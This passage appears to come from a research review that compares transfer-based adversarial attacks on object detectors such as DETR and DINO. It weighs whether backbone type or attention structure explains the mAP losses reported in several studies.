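Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the attention structure. Their attack shows that corrupting attention scores is an effective objective, but the perturbation passes from the pixels through the backbone first, so it can change the backbone's features as well as the attention computed from them. An experiment could separate the two effects by attacking the same detector's backbone features with the same budget. The results also don't isolate the effect on how the detector uses context to label objects, because the encoder also helps to separate and locate objects, and errors in any of these tasks lower mAP.

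### DINO with a ResNet-50

Jayasundara and colleagues also tested transfer between DETR and a version of DINO, both with ResNet-50 backbones. The unattacked mAPs were 42.1 and 49.2.

| Surrogate and black-box detector | AFOG | Attack on encoder attention |
|---|---|---|
| DETR to DINO | 17.8 | 12.2 |
| DINO to DETR | 13.2 | 12.4 |

DINO loses about three-quarters of its mAP to the attention attack crafted on DETR, even though the two detectors compute attention differently. Both also have encoders and object queries, so the test cannot separate the effect of the backbone from that of these shared parts.

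*AugTrans* (Pandey, Mi and colleagues, 2026) computed perturbations on a convolutional surrogate, a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50, using a budget of 5. At each of 160 steps, the attack averages the gradients from ten altered copies of the image. It rotates the copies by angles that grow during the attack, resizes them according to the three largest objects and adds noise. On COCO, it reduced DETR with a ResNet-50 from 42.5 to 2.8 mAP and left DINO with a ResNet-50 at 5.4. If that DINO's unattacked score was near the 49.2 in the table's test, it lost almost 90% of its mAP. The next best attack in the comparison left it at 15.1, a loss of about 70% on the same assumption.

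Adversarial images made with OSFD on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone removed only 15% of the mAP of DINO with a Swin-L backbone. The attacks, photographs and definitions of mAP all differ, so the contrast is not a controlled test of the backbone's effect. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that DINO's use of attention protects it.

Pandey and colleagues present their result as transfer between fundamentally different architectures, from convolutional networks to transformers. A simpler explanation for much of the effect is that the transformer detectors in this test had the same type of backbone as the surrogate. But the attack also cut the mAP of YOLOv5s, which does not use a ResNet-50, from 32.6 to 2.1, so the shared backbone doesn't explain everything. A strong enough untargeted attack can evidently transfer between different backbones, as OSFD did on YOLOX. The attack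 works about as well when it uses boxes predicted by the surrogate instead of the true ones, leaving YOLOv5s at 1.9 mAP and DINO at 6.3. All the figures come from single runs.

Older attacks show the same split between the two transformer detectors. Jayasundara and colleagues list five surrogate-based attacks, with budgets of about 16, that have results on both DETR with a ResNet-50 and DINO with a Swin-L. DETR lost between 32% and 70% of its mAP, and DINO lost between 11% and 26%. They cite DETR's losses as a sign that attacks transfer poorly from convolutional detectors to the DETR family, but DINO belongs to the same family and lost roughly a third as much.

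### What else differs between the detectors

Detectors differ in more than their backbones. In the benchmark by Winter and colleagues, the detectors that resist attacks best are also the most accurate. Unattacked mAP is 78.9 for FCOS and 80.3 for DETR, but 86.9 for Mask R-CNN, 87.5 for YOLOX and 89.6 for DINO. Newer detectors tend to have larger networks and different training methods, and either could reduce transfer even with the same type of backbone.

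Matching the type of backbone also solves only part of the problem. OSFD examples made on Mask R-CNN with a Swin-T backbone removed 40% of DINO's mAP, compared with 15% for those made on Faster R-CNN. The loss may not have been larger because DINO's Swin-L is much bigger than Swin-T. The split between convolutional and transformer backbones does not fully explain the results either, since examples made on YOLOv3, which has a convolutional backbone, removed 27%, more than those made on Faster R-CNN.

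*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* shows one way to separate such factors. It trained 60 classifiers by combining six backbones, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data, then measured transfer between all 3,540 ordered pairs of different models. An equivalent study of object detectors would also vary the head and include a wrong-label attack with and without helper objects. CAA's weak result on DINO was measured on the Swin-L version, while the strong results on DINO with a ResNet-50 are for attacks that count as successful if they cause any error. Running CAA on both versions of DINO would show whether a matching backbone is enough to make a chosen label transfer.
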